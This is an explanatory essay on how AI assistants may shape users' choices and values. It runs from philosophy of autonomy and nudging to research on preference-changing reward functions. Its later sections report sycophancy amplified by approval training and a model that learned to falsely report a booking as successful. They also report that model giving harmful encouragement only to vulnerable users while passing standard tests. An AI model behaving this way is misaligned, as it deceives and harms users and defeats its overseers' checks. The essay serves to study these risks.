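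The definitions also exclude pure accidents. If a software fault drops every Thursday email from the morning briefing and Denise misses a rehearsal, she hasn't been manipulated, because *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* limits even unintended manipulation to influence that isn't accidental. She can still complain that the provider was negligent and ask it to fix the fault. If she forgets how to plan a week because the assistant does it so well, she has become dependent on it, but nobody has manipulated her. If the provider could slant her summaries but never does, it isn't influencing her, so her complaint would have to be that it dominates her, in Pettit's sense.

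*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that people can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, and that researchers have to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. If the provider tricks Denise into buying the wrong sauce, she has lost about a dollar but is otherwise as much in charge of her life as before. She may lose considerably more if the provider's honest advice leads her to skip singing one Thursday after another.

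## Autonomy, paternalism and preferences the assistant has shaped

Denise used to want to go to choir on Thursdays. After two years of weekly plans from her assistant that left it out, she would rather stay at home, and she says she is happy with that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as living by reasons and motives that a person takes as her own and that don't come from "manipulative or distorting external forces". Denise takes her wish to stay at home as her own, but philosophers disagree about whether that is enough to make it autonomous.

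### What makes a wish one's own

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. Sider defines Frankfurt's terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to move you to act. An addict who hates his craving but gives in to it has a will he doesn't want. Frankfurt uses "wanton" for someone who doesn't care which of his desires moves him to act.

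Frankfurt was writing about free will, but other philosophers adopted his view as a model of autonomy. Gerald Dworkin's version at first required a person to identify with her desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he later dropped that condition and instead required, among other things, that she be able to ask whether she identifies with them.

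This account is useful when an assistant feeds a desire its user dislikes. If Denise keeps accepting ready meals but wishes she didn't want them, something has gone wrong by her own standards. But on this account, nothing is wrong with her Thursdays, because she wants to stay at home, likes being someone who takes it easy on weeknights, and could reconsider if she chose.

A well-known objection is that the second-order desire might not be hers either, in which case she would need a third-order desire to approve it, and so on. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* illustrates the problem with a woman raised to believe that women should be subordinate to men. On reflection, she thinks she is leading a good life and approves of her submissiveness. Most people would hesitate to call her autonomous, even though her desires fit together.

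John Christman therefore looks at how a desire came about. Roughly, he asks whether a person would feel alienated from her desire if she understood its history and nothing distorted her reflection on it. Denise could apply this test if she had the assistant's records, which might show that it dropped choir after two absences and never raised the subject again. Her wish would pass if she didn't mind, because she had been tired anyway, and fail if she felt that someone had taken something from her.

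The test needs some account of which influences distort a person's desires, since every desire is influenced by something. Denise may love singing because her mother made her go to church. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) propose a modest minimum requirement, that a person be able to become aware that her values have shifted. Otherwise she can't judge whether the change fits her deepest commitments.

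Relational accounts of autonomy respond to early feminist writers, who distrusted the ideal because it seemed to promote a "masculinist" picture of the person (Stoljar 2024, *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*). Relational theorists keep the ideal but point out that people learn to govern themselves from others, and need others to keep doing it. Some go further and treat a person's social position as part of autonomy itself, so that someone dominated by another person lacks autonomy however content she feels. The choir friend who rings to ask where Denise has been helps keep her in charge of her own life. An assistant could support that by putting the call through, or undermine it by sending a polite excuse.

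Philosophers also disagree about whether autonomy limits what a person may want. Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, contrasts formal accounts, which set no such limits, with accounts that require a capacity to recognise and respond to the norms that apply to one's choices. The formal accounts have an advantage here, because it is hard to believe that a person who prefers her sofa to a choir cannot be autonomous.

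### Wishes that shrink to fit

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable, uses the phrase "adaptive preferences" for wants that change, without the person noticing, to match what is available. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might, and from learning by experience that something isn't worth having. One sign of adaptation is that the old want returns when the option becomes available again. Someone who has tried both alternatives and learned which she prefers is less likely to return to her old preference.

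Denise could still go to choir, but an option that never appears in a busy person's plan is nearly as out of reach as the grapes. She could test whether she has merely adapted to staying home by having the assistant list rehearsals again for six weeks. If she started looking forward to them, her contentment at home was probably adaptation. If she went twice and was bored, she probably does prefer staying home.

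However, putting choir back in the plan also steers her. She might begin to want it because the assistant lists it, just as she stopped wanting it when the assistant left it out. In that case the experiment would show that her wishes follow the plan, but not which wish is her own.

All of these tests run into difficulty because they require Denise to judge a wish with a mind that the assistant may have helped to form. Her idea of a good week, one with nothing overdue and an early night, may come from a hundred plans designed to produce such weeks. If she asks the assistant how she stopped singing, the history that Christman wants her to reflect on will come from the provider's product. A relational theorist would tell her to consult her friends, but she may have fewer of them by now.

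Denise's approval still counts for something. Parents, schools and marriages also shape both what people want and how they judge it, so if such influence made approval worthless, nobody would be autonomous. She also lived for more than fifty years before she had the assistant, and her sister remembers those years. The problem is worse for a fourteen-year-old who has had an assistant since she first began to make her own choices.

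A reasonable approach is to treat later approval as evidence, and to ask whether the person would have approved of the opposite choice just as easily. If Denise would now be equally pleased with a life full of rehearsals, had the assistant scheduled them every week, her satisfaction is very weak evidence that leaving them out was good for her. It is much stronger evidence if she would have complained about the rehearsals within a month.

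### "As judged by themselves"

Paternalism means interfering with or steering people for their own good without their say. The same question arises for its best-known modern defence, *Nudge* (2008), in which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended nudges that make people better off "as judged by themselves". In a typical case, an employer enrols its staff in a pension plan and lets anyone opt out. Making the employee's own judgement the standard is meant to answer the old complaint that paternalists impose their own values.

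The standard "better off, as judged by themselves" works well when people already have a clear wish. If Denise has said that she wants to save for a trip with her sister, an assistant that lists cheaper groceries first helps her do what she decided. The standard works less well when the assistant's steering has produced the judgement itself. Two years ago Denise would have said that missing choir made her worse off, and now she says the opposite. Always trusting her earlier judgement would mean that nobody could ever change her mind for the better, while always trusting her later one would excuse any steering that succeeded. In a 2018 comment on the phrase, Sunstein accepted that it doesn't give one right answer when people would be content with either result, or when the nudge shapes the preferences they judge by.

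Sunstein's other main argument is that nudges are inevitable, because every choice has to be presented in some way. He has a point, since a weekly plan either lists choir or doesn't. But Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, points out that an employer can make people choose whether to enroll instead of setting a default. An assistant could likewise ask Denise about Thursday. Koralus accepts that asking about everything would overwhelm people, so some defaults have to stay.

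Koralus also thinks Sunstein uses the word "architecture" too broadly. Sunstein counts a steep hill or a full moon as part of the arrangement that influences a choice, even if nobody is responsible for it. Koralus replies that one could equally call the uncharted Amazon rainforest a garden and conclude that gardeners are inevitable. Old cities took shape without a planner, but that doesn't justify knocking them down. Similarly, the fact that Denise's week always had some shape doesn't justify a company in choosing it.

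### From nudges to soft totalitarianism

Koralus, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks people face a dilemma. They may be unable to cope with modern life without AI, but if they use it they may drift into "autocomplete for life", a phrase he takes from Brendan McCord. He argues that nudging through AI could turn soft paternalism into soft totalitarianism, in which a few designers shape everyone's decisions invisibly and without force.

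Koralus's argument starts from how societies learn. Prices come from millions of separate decisions, and scientific knowledge from many research teams that check one another. These processes correct mistakes that no central planner would notice, so he cares less about whether a default is right today than about whether people can still adapt when it stops being right. He gives the example of pensions, which many employees got for much of the twentieth century without having to decide anything. When the rules changed, they suddenly had to plan, and he thinks the old system had probably left them less able to do so.

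AI makes this worse, in his view, because it can extend nudging to any decision and tailor it to each person. Sunstein sees the tailoring as an improvement. Warning labels on sugary drinks, for instance, do little for people who lack self-control and annoy those who have it, so a system that showed them only to people who would benefit might help. Koralus asks who would buy an agent that showed them gruesome warnings they dislike. He concludes that such nudges only make sense if somebody other than the user controls the agent. Personal nudges also leave people with no shared experience to complain about, as with the separate plans of Denise and her neighbour.

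He adds that people partly discover what they value by making decisions. An assistant that makes many of those decisions for its user could change the standards the user applies to later ones, including the decision to keep using the assistant.

"Totalitarianism" is too strong a word for what exists now. Denise can choose among several companies, while a totalitarian state tolerates no rivals, and Koralus's argument is mainly about systems with enough central control to nudge a whole country or industry. It also isn't clear that the nudges would be strong enough. To dispute that framing effects are everywhere, Koralus cites a 2022 analysis that found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. If ordinary nudges do so little, he needs a reason to expect AI nudges to do more. Personalisation and daily repetition might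 provide one, but only experiments can show whether they do.

The argument about learning is stronger because it applies even when there is no tyrant and every nudge is good. If Denise never decides how to spend her evenings, she gets no practice at it, and she will struggle if her life changes in a way the assistant doesn't understand.

### An assistant that asks questions

Koralus would rather have assistants question people, as Socrates did, than steer them. He starts from the idea that a question can change someone's mind and still leave the new view their own, whoever asked it. If a friend asks Denise what she would miss most about the flat, and she realises that she wants to be there when her sister clears it, the decision to go is hers.

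He calls the goal "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for questioning. A judgement is in equilibrium if it would stay the same whichever questions the person considered from an appropriate range. In his example, someone in a hurry usually orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would make the same choice after thinking about it. A delivery app then shows him what is most popular today. He orders that instead for fear of missing out, a reason he wouldn't stand by if he thought about it. The app has made it harder for him to choose as he would on reflection, without removing any options.

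Koralus models the assistant on a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students face the main questions on a subject but doesn't try to convert them. He wants the system to be private, secure and under its user's control, and imagines a market in which people choose among agents and sets of questions.

Answering questions takes time. Suppose Denise's assistant makes 60 small choices a week and asks three questions about each, at 20 seconds a question. She would spend an hour a week answering, which is probably longer than she would take to plan the week herself. Koralus recognizes that unlimited questioning leads to paralysis. He says that people need only respond to questions when they come up, and that someone with a well-stocked fridge can choose dinner without an inquiry. So the assistant should ask about choir but choose the pasta sauce without asking. But unless Denise has listed which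 matters deserve a question, the assistant will decide that too.

Questions can steer users as well. "You've missed choir twice, do you want to keep Thursday free for it?" and "Do you really have the energy for choir this week?" are about the same rehearsal but will probably get different answers. Koralus concedes that a sophist can resemble a philosopher, and that a tutor's own views influence which questions come up. He answers that the system must itself be seeking the truth. That is a demanding requirement for a commercial product, and a user would find it very hard to verify.

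Koralus offers an outline of a design, and he admits that building it poses serious conceptual and technical problems. As an early sign that it could work, he cites a study in which conversations with an AI lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The AI in that study was trying to persuade people with evidence, however, so it shows that such conversations can change minds, which isn't the same as showing that they leave people in charge of the change. (The Cosmos Institute, which produced the lecture on Tocqueville and AI, funded Koralus's work.)

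Still, asking seems better than silently leaving things out. Even from a loaded question, Denise learns that there is something to decide. It would also help if some of the questions came from people the provider doesn't control, because a view that only the assistant has questioned hasn't been tested very hard. Her sister, for example, may ask why Denise stopped singing, and ask it in a way that no product would.

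### Should people hand over less?

In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), Danaher is less worried. He considers the objections that outsourcing thought to software weakens the mind, takes away autonomy and damages relationships. He finds some merit in each, but doesn't think any of them justifies rejecting assistants altogether.

Nicholas Carr argued that people who stop thinking about small things lose the ability to think about large ones. He relied partly on an experiment in which people whose software gave them hints solved a logic puzzle faster at first, but those without hints did better later and remembered the solution better eight months on. Danaher accepts that people get worse at tasks they hand over, but he doubts that this always matters. He found tracking his spending mind-numbing and did it badly. His bank's software now does it for him, and although he has probably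 lost what little skill he had, he saves more money. Relief from such chores may even free up attention, since research on scarcity suggests that people who are short of money or time have less of it for everything else.

So he asks whether a task is valuable in itself or only for its results, and how likely the user is to lose access to the tool. By this standard, Denise can hand over the grocery list without worry, but she should be more careful with anything she enjoys or would have to do alone if the service ended.

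Danaher uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's three conditions for autonomy: reasons a person can understand, an adequate range of good options, and freedom from coercion and manipulation. An assistant can help with the second by cutting thousands of options down to a few. Its greatest threat is to the third, because commercial companies build most assistants and can learn which arrangement of options works on each user. But Danaher points out that nobody has ever formed their preferences entirely on their own, and that the Church shaped the choices of ordinary Europeans for centuries, often very restrictively.

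He also thinks it is easier to find someone to blame when a few well-known companies are in control. His example is Cambridge Analytica, a firm involved in a scandal over the targeting of voters with Facebook data. Exposure of the scandal led to public and legal scrutiny. Koralus uses the same scandal to show that personal messages are hard for the public to see. The two points are compatible because a company is easy to hold to account only after someone has found out what it did.

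Danaher's last safeguard is the user's own judgement. He says that no third party can second-guess whether a choice has made someone happy, so people should feel free to overrule an assistant or stop using it. This is plausible for how Denise feels on a Thursday evening, but it doesn't settle whether she would feel better still in the choir, or whether the assistant has shaped what satisfies her. His advice to consider each task separately was also easier to follow in 2018. An assistant that manages daily life handles hundreds of tasks, and most users will decide once for all of them, when they connect their accounts.

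The objection about relationships comes from the philosopher Evan Selinger, who criticised apps that automatically send affectionate messages to a partner. He called them deceptive, but Danaher replies that someone can schedule a message and still mean it. Danaher takes more seriously Selinger's other point, that some messages matter because the sender is thinking of the other person at that moment. That may be true of a text saying "I love you", though not of one saying that the sender has arrived safely. But people also say "I love you" without thinking when no software is involved, so anyone who objects only to the software has to explain the difference.

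Danaher's framework applies more clearly to Denise's reply to her sister than to anything else in her week. The sister wanted to know whether Denise would come in March, but she may also have wanted her to think about their mother's flat for a few minutes. Denise changed only one word of the assistant's draft. Danaher would probably tell her to write the reply herself and let the assistant answer the dentist.

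### Is the assistant part of her mind?

One reply to these worries is that Denise hasn't handed anything over to the assistant, because it has become part of how she thinks. Danaher accepts a mild version of this, in which thinking is spread across brains, bodies and surroundings. A person with pen and paper can do sums she couldn't do in her head, and nobody thinks she is worse off for using them.

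The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the stronger claim in 1998. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, much as someone else would remember it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it without checking. On this view, asking whether Denise could plan a week without her assistant is as unfair as asking whether Otto could find the museum without his notebook.

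This is a good answer to people who think using a tool is a kind of weakness, and it may correctly describe an assistant for someone with a failing memory. But Otto's notebook doesn't change overnight, whereas the provider can alter how Denise's assistant uses what it has stored about her. Clark and Chalmers also mentioned that Otto had at some point consciously endorsed what was in his notebook, although they weren't sure this was essential. Denise never approved most of what her assistant has stored.

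Otto has to trust his notebook without checking it, and this kind of trust is also what makes soft control possible. If the assistant is part of Denise's mind, a company that adjusts it for business reasons is doing something close to tampering with her memory. The reply therefore gives her a reason to demand more protection, such as the right to inspect what the assistant has stored and to refuse updates.

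### Losing a skill and losing one's values

Buijsman and colleagues divide autonomy within an area of life into skilled competence, which is the ability to make informed judgements in that area, and authentic value formation, which is the ability to form values and preferences there that are really one's own. An assistant can damage either ability without affecting the other.

Competence suffers immediately when people can't tell that a tool is failing. A damaged shovel looks and feels wrong, and radiologists learn to recognise when a patient's breathing will spoil a scan. AI systems rarely show such signs, so people trust them too much or too little. Skills also fade over time, and people lose confidence in the skills they still have. Buijsman and colleagues cite studies reporting this among doctors, auditors and financial professionals.

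They don't regard every such loss as a problem. A programmer who relies on a coding assistant may lose some of her ability to write code alone. If she and the assistant together write better programs than she used to, she has given up autonomy in one task and gained it in pursuing her larger goals. She can notice the loss the next time she has to work without help, and practice may bring the skill back.

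A change in values differs from a loss of skill because it also affects how the person judges the change. The programmer who has lost her skill still wants good programs and can see that she is struggling, but someone whose values have changed may see nothing to repair. Even if she finds out, she holds two inconsistent sets of values, and part of her will resist going back. Buijsman and colleagues therefore consider manipulation that slowly changes values harder to detect and undo than manipulation of a single act.

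Buijsman and colleagues have reasonable evidence for the first step. In one experiment they describe, people wrote about social media with an assistant that had a built-in slant, and their stated opinions moved towards it. Only 10 per cent noticed the slant when it matched their own view, and 30 per cent when it didn't. But the experiment measured opinions about social media after one session, not changes in people's central values. Such a short experiment also can't show whether small shifts accumulate over repeated use, and Buijsman and colleagues say that they postulate this long-term effect.

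Planning a week also doesn't fit neatly on either side of their distinction. It looks like a skill, and Denise might be as happy to lose it as the programmer is to forget some syntax. But deciding between a rehearsal and an early night is one of the ways she finds out what she cares about. If Koralus is right that people discover their values partly by deciding, giving up this skill could gradually weaken her understanding of her own values, whereas forgetting how to compare grocery prices wouldn't.

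One remedy that Buijsman and colleagues recommend, giving people a task of their own, suits this case. People whose job is to correct a machine's work do worse, because they stop paying attention and lose practice. In a breast-screening trial, a radiologist and an AI system each read the scans independently, and the clinic followed up whenever either flagged a possible cancer. This approach found more cancers than the usual pair of radiologists, and the radiologist kept practising.

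Denise could do something similar by taking about two minutes on Sunday, before she opens the assistant, to write down the three things she most wants from the week. The assistant could still arrange everything else, and she would have a dated record, in her own words, of what she wanted before it made any suggestions. If choir disappeared from her list after a few months, she would at least be able to see that it had gone, though not why.

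## Formal models and training simulations

Formal models and training experiments suggest that choir could disappear from Denise's Sunday list without anyone at the provider wanting her to stay at home. If the assistant's reward depends on what she does, steering her may be an easy way to get more of it.

### An agent rewarded for what its user does

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, then at the University of Bristol, described this situation in a 2018 paper that AIhub's *AI and human autonomy* (2020) summarises. In their model, a software agent chooses what to show a user, observes what she does and collects a reward that depends on her action. It then updates its estimates of her and chooses again. Each time, it looks for the option with the highest expected reward:

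expected reward of an option = sum, over everything she might do, of (probability that she does it × reward if she does)

The user's benefit doesn't appear in this sum. Suppose an assistant earns one point whenever Denise accepts a dinner suggestion. If she accepts soup 60 per cent of the time and a ready meal 70 per cent of the time, the assistant will learn to suggest the ready meal, whether she accepts it because she loves ready meals or because she is too tired to refuse.

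The model separates four ways the assistant can earn the point. In trading, the assistant finds a dinner that Denise really wants, so both sides gain. In nudging, it lists the ready meal first because she tends to take whatever is at the top. In coercion, it removes options or attaches conditions to them, for instance by making her watch an advertisement before she can see the plan. In deception, it misdescribes what she will get, for instance by listing a recipe that takes an hour as "20-minute".

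A designer who wants only trades can't get them just by rewarding acceptance, because all four methods earn the same point. Sorting them afterwards is also hard, because telling a trade from a nudge requires knowing what Denise wants, and the software has data only on what she accepts. The model classifies cases but doesn't measure how often each occurs. It also mostly covers one exchange at a time, although Burr and his co-authors warned that feedback loops could gradually change a user's beliefs and wants as well.

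### When the user's preferences change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) builds that slower change into a mathematical model. AI researchers often describe a task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and a reward function that scores each step. The system looks for the way of acting with the highest expected total reward. In this standard model the reward function stays fixed, so it only fits people whose preferences never change.

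A dynamic reward Markov decision process drops this assumption. It adds the person's "cognitive state", θ, which covers anything that affects how she judges things, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change θ as well as the situation, and each θ has its own reward function. The same person can therefore give the same week of dinners two different scores, and someone has to decide which score counts.

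An invented example shows how much that decision matters. Denise values a week of home cooking at 6 and a week of delivered meals at 4. If the assistant pushes delivery in week one, her tastes change, and from week two she values delivery at 9 and cooking at 3. The totals over ten weeks are as follows.

| Preferences used for scoring | Pushing delivery | Home cooking |
|---|---|---|
| Those she holds at the time | 4 + 9 × 9 = 85 | 10 × 6 = 60 |
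| Her original ones | 10 × 4 = 40 | 10 × 6 = 60 |
| Those she has after the push | 10 × 9 = 90 | 10 × 3 = 30 |

An assistant trained to satisfy Denise each week would push her toward delivery, even if nobody at the provider cared whether she cooked. Her satisfaction would rise from 6 to 9, which would look like a success in a customer survey, even though Denise in week one would have considered it a change for the worse.

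The assistant's choice also depends on how far ahead it plans. Over one week, pushing earns 4 and cooking earns 6, so a short-sighted assistant would leave her alone. Over two weeks, pushing earns 13 and cooking earns 12, so an assistant that plans that far ahead would push. But shortening the horizon doesn't always help. Clickbait brings an immediate reward but reduces trust later, so a short-sighted system chooses it and a far-sighted one may not. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

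We also can't tell from the numbers whether the influence was bad. Suppose we replace home cooking with an evening on the sofa, and delivery with a swimming class that Denise doesn't much fancy at first but loves from the second week. Every score stays the same, but the assistant now looks like a good coach. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with their own examples, and conclude that it may sometimes be impossible to identify the right standard from the mathematics alone.

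### Eight standards and their faults

They compare eight standards that a designer might give such a system. The table applies them to Denise's dinners, assuming that without the assistant she would have kept cooking and kept the same tastes.

| Standard | Whose judgement counts | Result for Denise | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | Pushes delivery, 85 to 60 | Rewards changing her wants when that pays later |
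| Final reward | Hers at the end of whichever path she took | Pushes delivery, 90 to 60 | Ignores her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Cooking, 60 to 40 | Can hold her to wants she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | Hers as it would have developed without the assistant | Cooking | Gives up on helping her improve on that development |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, with no plan allowed to alter how her wants develop | Cooking | May leave the assistant almost nothing to do |
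| Myopic reward | Hers now, looking one step ahead | Cooking | Plans poorly and can still choose clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that somebody declares correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have, each with a veto | Leaves her cooking | One objection can block any change |

Under final reward, cooking scores 60 and not 30, because a Denise whom nobody pushed still has her original tastes at the end.

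Initial reward can produce influence too, although it looks like the safe choice. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry, which changes what he wants, and then keeps him writing while he is miserable.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows the assistant to act only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as having no assistant. Among the plans that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This permits influence that every version would welcome. But the original Denise scores any week of delivery below cooking, so she vetoes delivery. In the relabelled example, she would veto the swimming class too.

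The eight standards fail for related reasons. Counting preferences that the assistant helped to form gives it a reason to form convenient ones, but ignoring them denies it credit for the changes people want from a teacher or a therapist. The failure of these eight doesn't prove that every other standard must fail. The comparison also makes the designers' task easier than it really is, by assuming they know a person's preferences and exactly how these would change. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously hopeful, since people manage to help friends whose wants change without a theory of how to do it.

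They match some of the standards to existing training methods, with simplifications. Training recommender systems to maximise engagement over time resembles real-time reward. Chatbots are usually tuned using judgements people make after reading an answer, which resembles final reward.

Their framework gives Denise no direct way to say that she doesn't want to become someone who prefers delivery, the kind of wish that philosophical tests of endorsement rely on. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) assumes that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so the task is to judge which changes are good. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers whole populations instead of a single user, and their norms change while AI systems are trying to follow them.

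### How training on approval produces sycophancy

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It is the best-studied case of an assistant steering users without being told to. Developers commonly show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a separate reward model to predict their choices. They then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

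Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a chatbot more agreeable. In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how hard the developer optimises. Suppose a user is wrong about something and, before training, a model would agree with him in 30 answers out of 100. If agreeing earns one point more than correcting him, agreement rises to about 54 in 100 when β is 1 and about 76 when β is 2. If correcting him earns the extra point instead, agreement falls to about 14 when β is 1. Training can therefore strengthen either habit, depending on which one the reward favours. A model that initially agreed in only 1 answer out of 100 would reach only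 about 3 when β is 1 and agreement earns the extra point.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour agreeing with users or correcting them. They added a user's mistaken view to factual questions, generated 64 answers to each that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When they generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the others. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing with false claims, but this requires a program that reliably detects agreement, including agreement expressed through selective emphasis.

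They also suggest that the problem may be worse when the person who asked the question rates the answer, since she is more likely to share the mistake. This conjecture matters for assistants because their users are the obvious source of free ratings. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites findings that people rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use them again.

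*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, found it too simple to say that people like flattery and models learn it from them. The study checked three collections of human judgements, counting agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim didn't deserve it. In one collection, the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two in 35.5 per cent of cases and the less agreeable in 24.9 per cent, with the rest tied. In another, the difference was only 1.5 percentage points. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

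There were exceptions when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. In these cases, people voting on an open website favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while annotators recruited to represent diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one. This fits Shapira's result reasonably well, because the reward can wrongly favour agreement in some cases even when the overall preference is weak.

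The larger effect came after training. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed a person's personality also raised it, even when that person was not the user. Long impersonal text lowered it slightly. The profiles and questions were synthetic, and each test covered only one reply. Still, an assistant that manages someone's daily life always has something like a profile available, and its provider markets this as an advantage.

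### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on users' approval would lead it to manipulate or deceive them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave it a thumbs up or down, and the researchers repeatedly retrained it on the results.

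In one setting, the model's ticket-booking tool failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage people who wanted to hear that their drug use or violence was fine. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds.

The most worrying result came from a simulation in which only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement and the rest gave sensible feedback. The background descriptions of the 2 per cent suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else proper advice. An inspector who read conversations with 50 randomly chosen users would have about a 36 per cent chance of seeing none of the vulnerable ones. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity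 also showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data backfired. The booking assistant stopped lying about its success but learned to talk people out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. Adding safety training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harm as good for the user, though such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

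These were small models by today's standards, and the researchers admit that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. Later work has extended parts of the result. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, and found that better performance came with more misaligned behaviour. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) shows how ordinary the choice of target can look. One of its tasks measured engagement by how much money the simulated user agreed to donate, up to $2.

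Meta has tried this kind of training on real people. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict when people would attach a heart to a reply from Meta AI, the company's general chatbot, and added that model's score to the usual rewards for helpfulness and safety. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, but people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the following week. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version with the strongest heart reward received 28 per cent more hearts than the version without a heart reward.

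The chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell somewhat. When training put too much weight on hearts, a model began ending its replies with "Bye! Sending Love!" This confirms that a company can change a chatbot's manner by training it on what users like, and that the chatbot may find a silly shortcut. But a rise in hearts isn't enough to tell whether the model has learned to pick out susceptible people, so it isn't evidence for or against the finding about the 2 per cent.

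### From simulated people to products

A simulated user may be easier to read and to sway than a real one. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) tested language models playing people by making changes that should not have affected a particular choice. In one set-up, Gemma-2-27B's probability of picking a given option still shifted by about 51 percentage points. If a model told to play a gullible patient becomes gullible about everything, a chatbot will identify such patients more easily than it would real ones. Williams and colleagues also used Gemma-2-27B when they repeated their experiments on other models, but as the chatbot rather than the simulated user.

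Simulations can still be useful for testing a mechanism. In *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that fluent, human-like output isn't by itself evidence for a theory. They instead vary one condition at a time and check whether simulated behaviour changes as the theory predicts. The work on feedback meets that standard fairly well, since changing who gave the approval changed what the model learned.

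Nobody can work out from a simulation how many of Denise's suggestions are slanted, because that depends on what her provider rewards, how strongly it optimises and what its safety checks catch. Simulations could overstate the problem, since real users complain, compare notes and lose interest. They could also understate it, since Williams and colleagues couldn't get training to work reliably over conversations of up to ten turns, whereas Denise has used her assistant for two years.

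The assistant could have left out the choir rehearsal because it was trained with a reward for plans that users accept without changes, and an emptier week gives them less to change. It could equally be following a simple rule that drops events someone has skipped twice. The provider could find out by training two versions of the assistant, one with that reward and one without, and counting how many Thursday evenings each leaves free.

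## Controlled experiments on influence and dependence

Researchers have run experiments to test whether real people would go along with an assistant that steers them, because simulations can only show how an assistant might learn to do so. The experiments have involved more than 25,000 people, mostly volunteers from online panels who used an AI for 10 or 20 minutes for a small payment. Some experiments measured whether the AI changed what people thought or chose. Others took the AI away and measured how well people managed without it.

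A randomised experiment assigns the AI by chance, so the groups start out much alike and a large difference between them afterwards probably comes from the AI. Without random assignment, someone comparing users with non-users might blame the assistant for the effects of tiredness, because tired, busy people may be more likely both to buy an assistant and to skip choir. But an experiment only shows what the AI changed relative to whatever the other group got, which could be a search engine, a different AI or nothing.

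### Changing people's minds

An assistant can move people's opinions without arguing with them. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment on writing about social media that Buijsman and colleagues cite, which had 1,506 participants. Those given a slanted assistant tended to favor its view, both in their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and in a survey afterwards. Many people probably don't have firm views on social media, which may have made them easier to sway. Still, the result suggests that Denise might come to believe she is too busy in March partly because she sent her sister a message implying it.

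AI systems can also argue openly, and they now do it better than people trained to do it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

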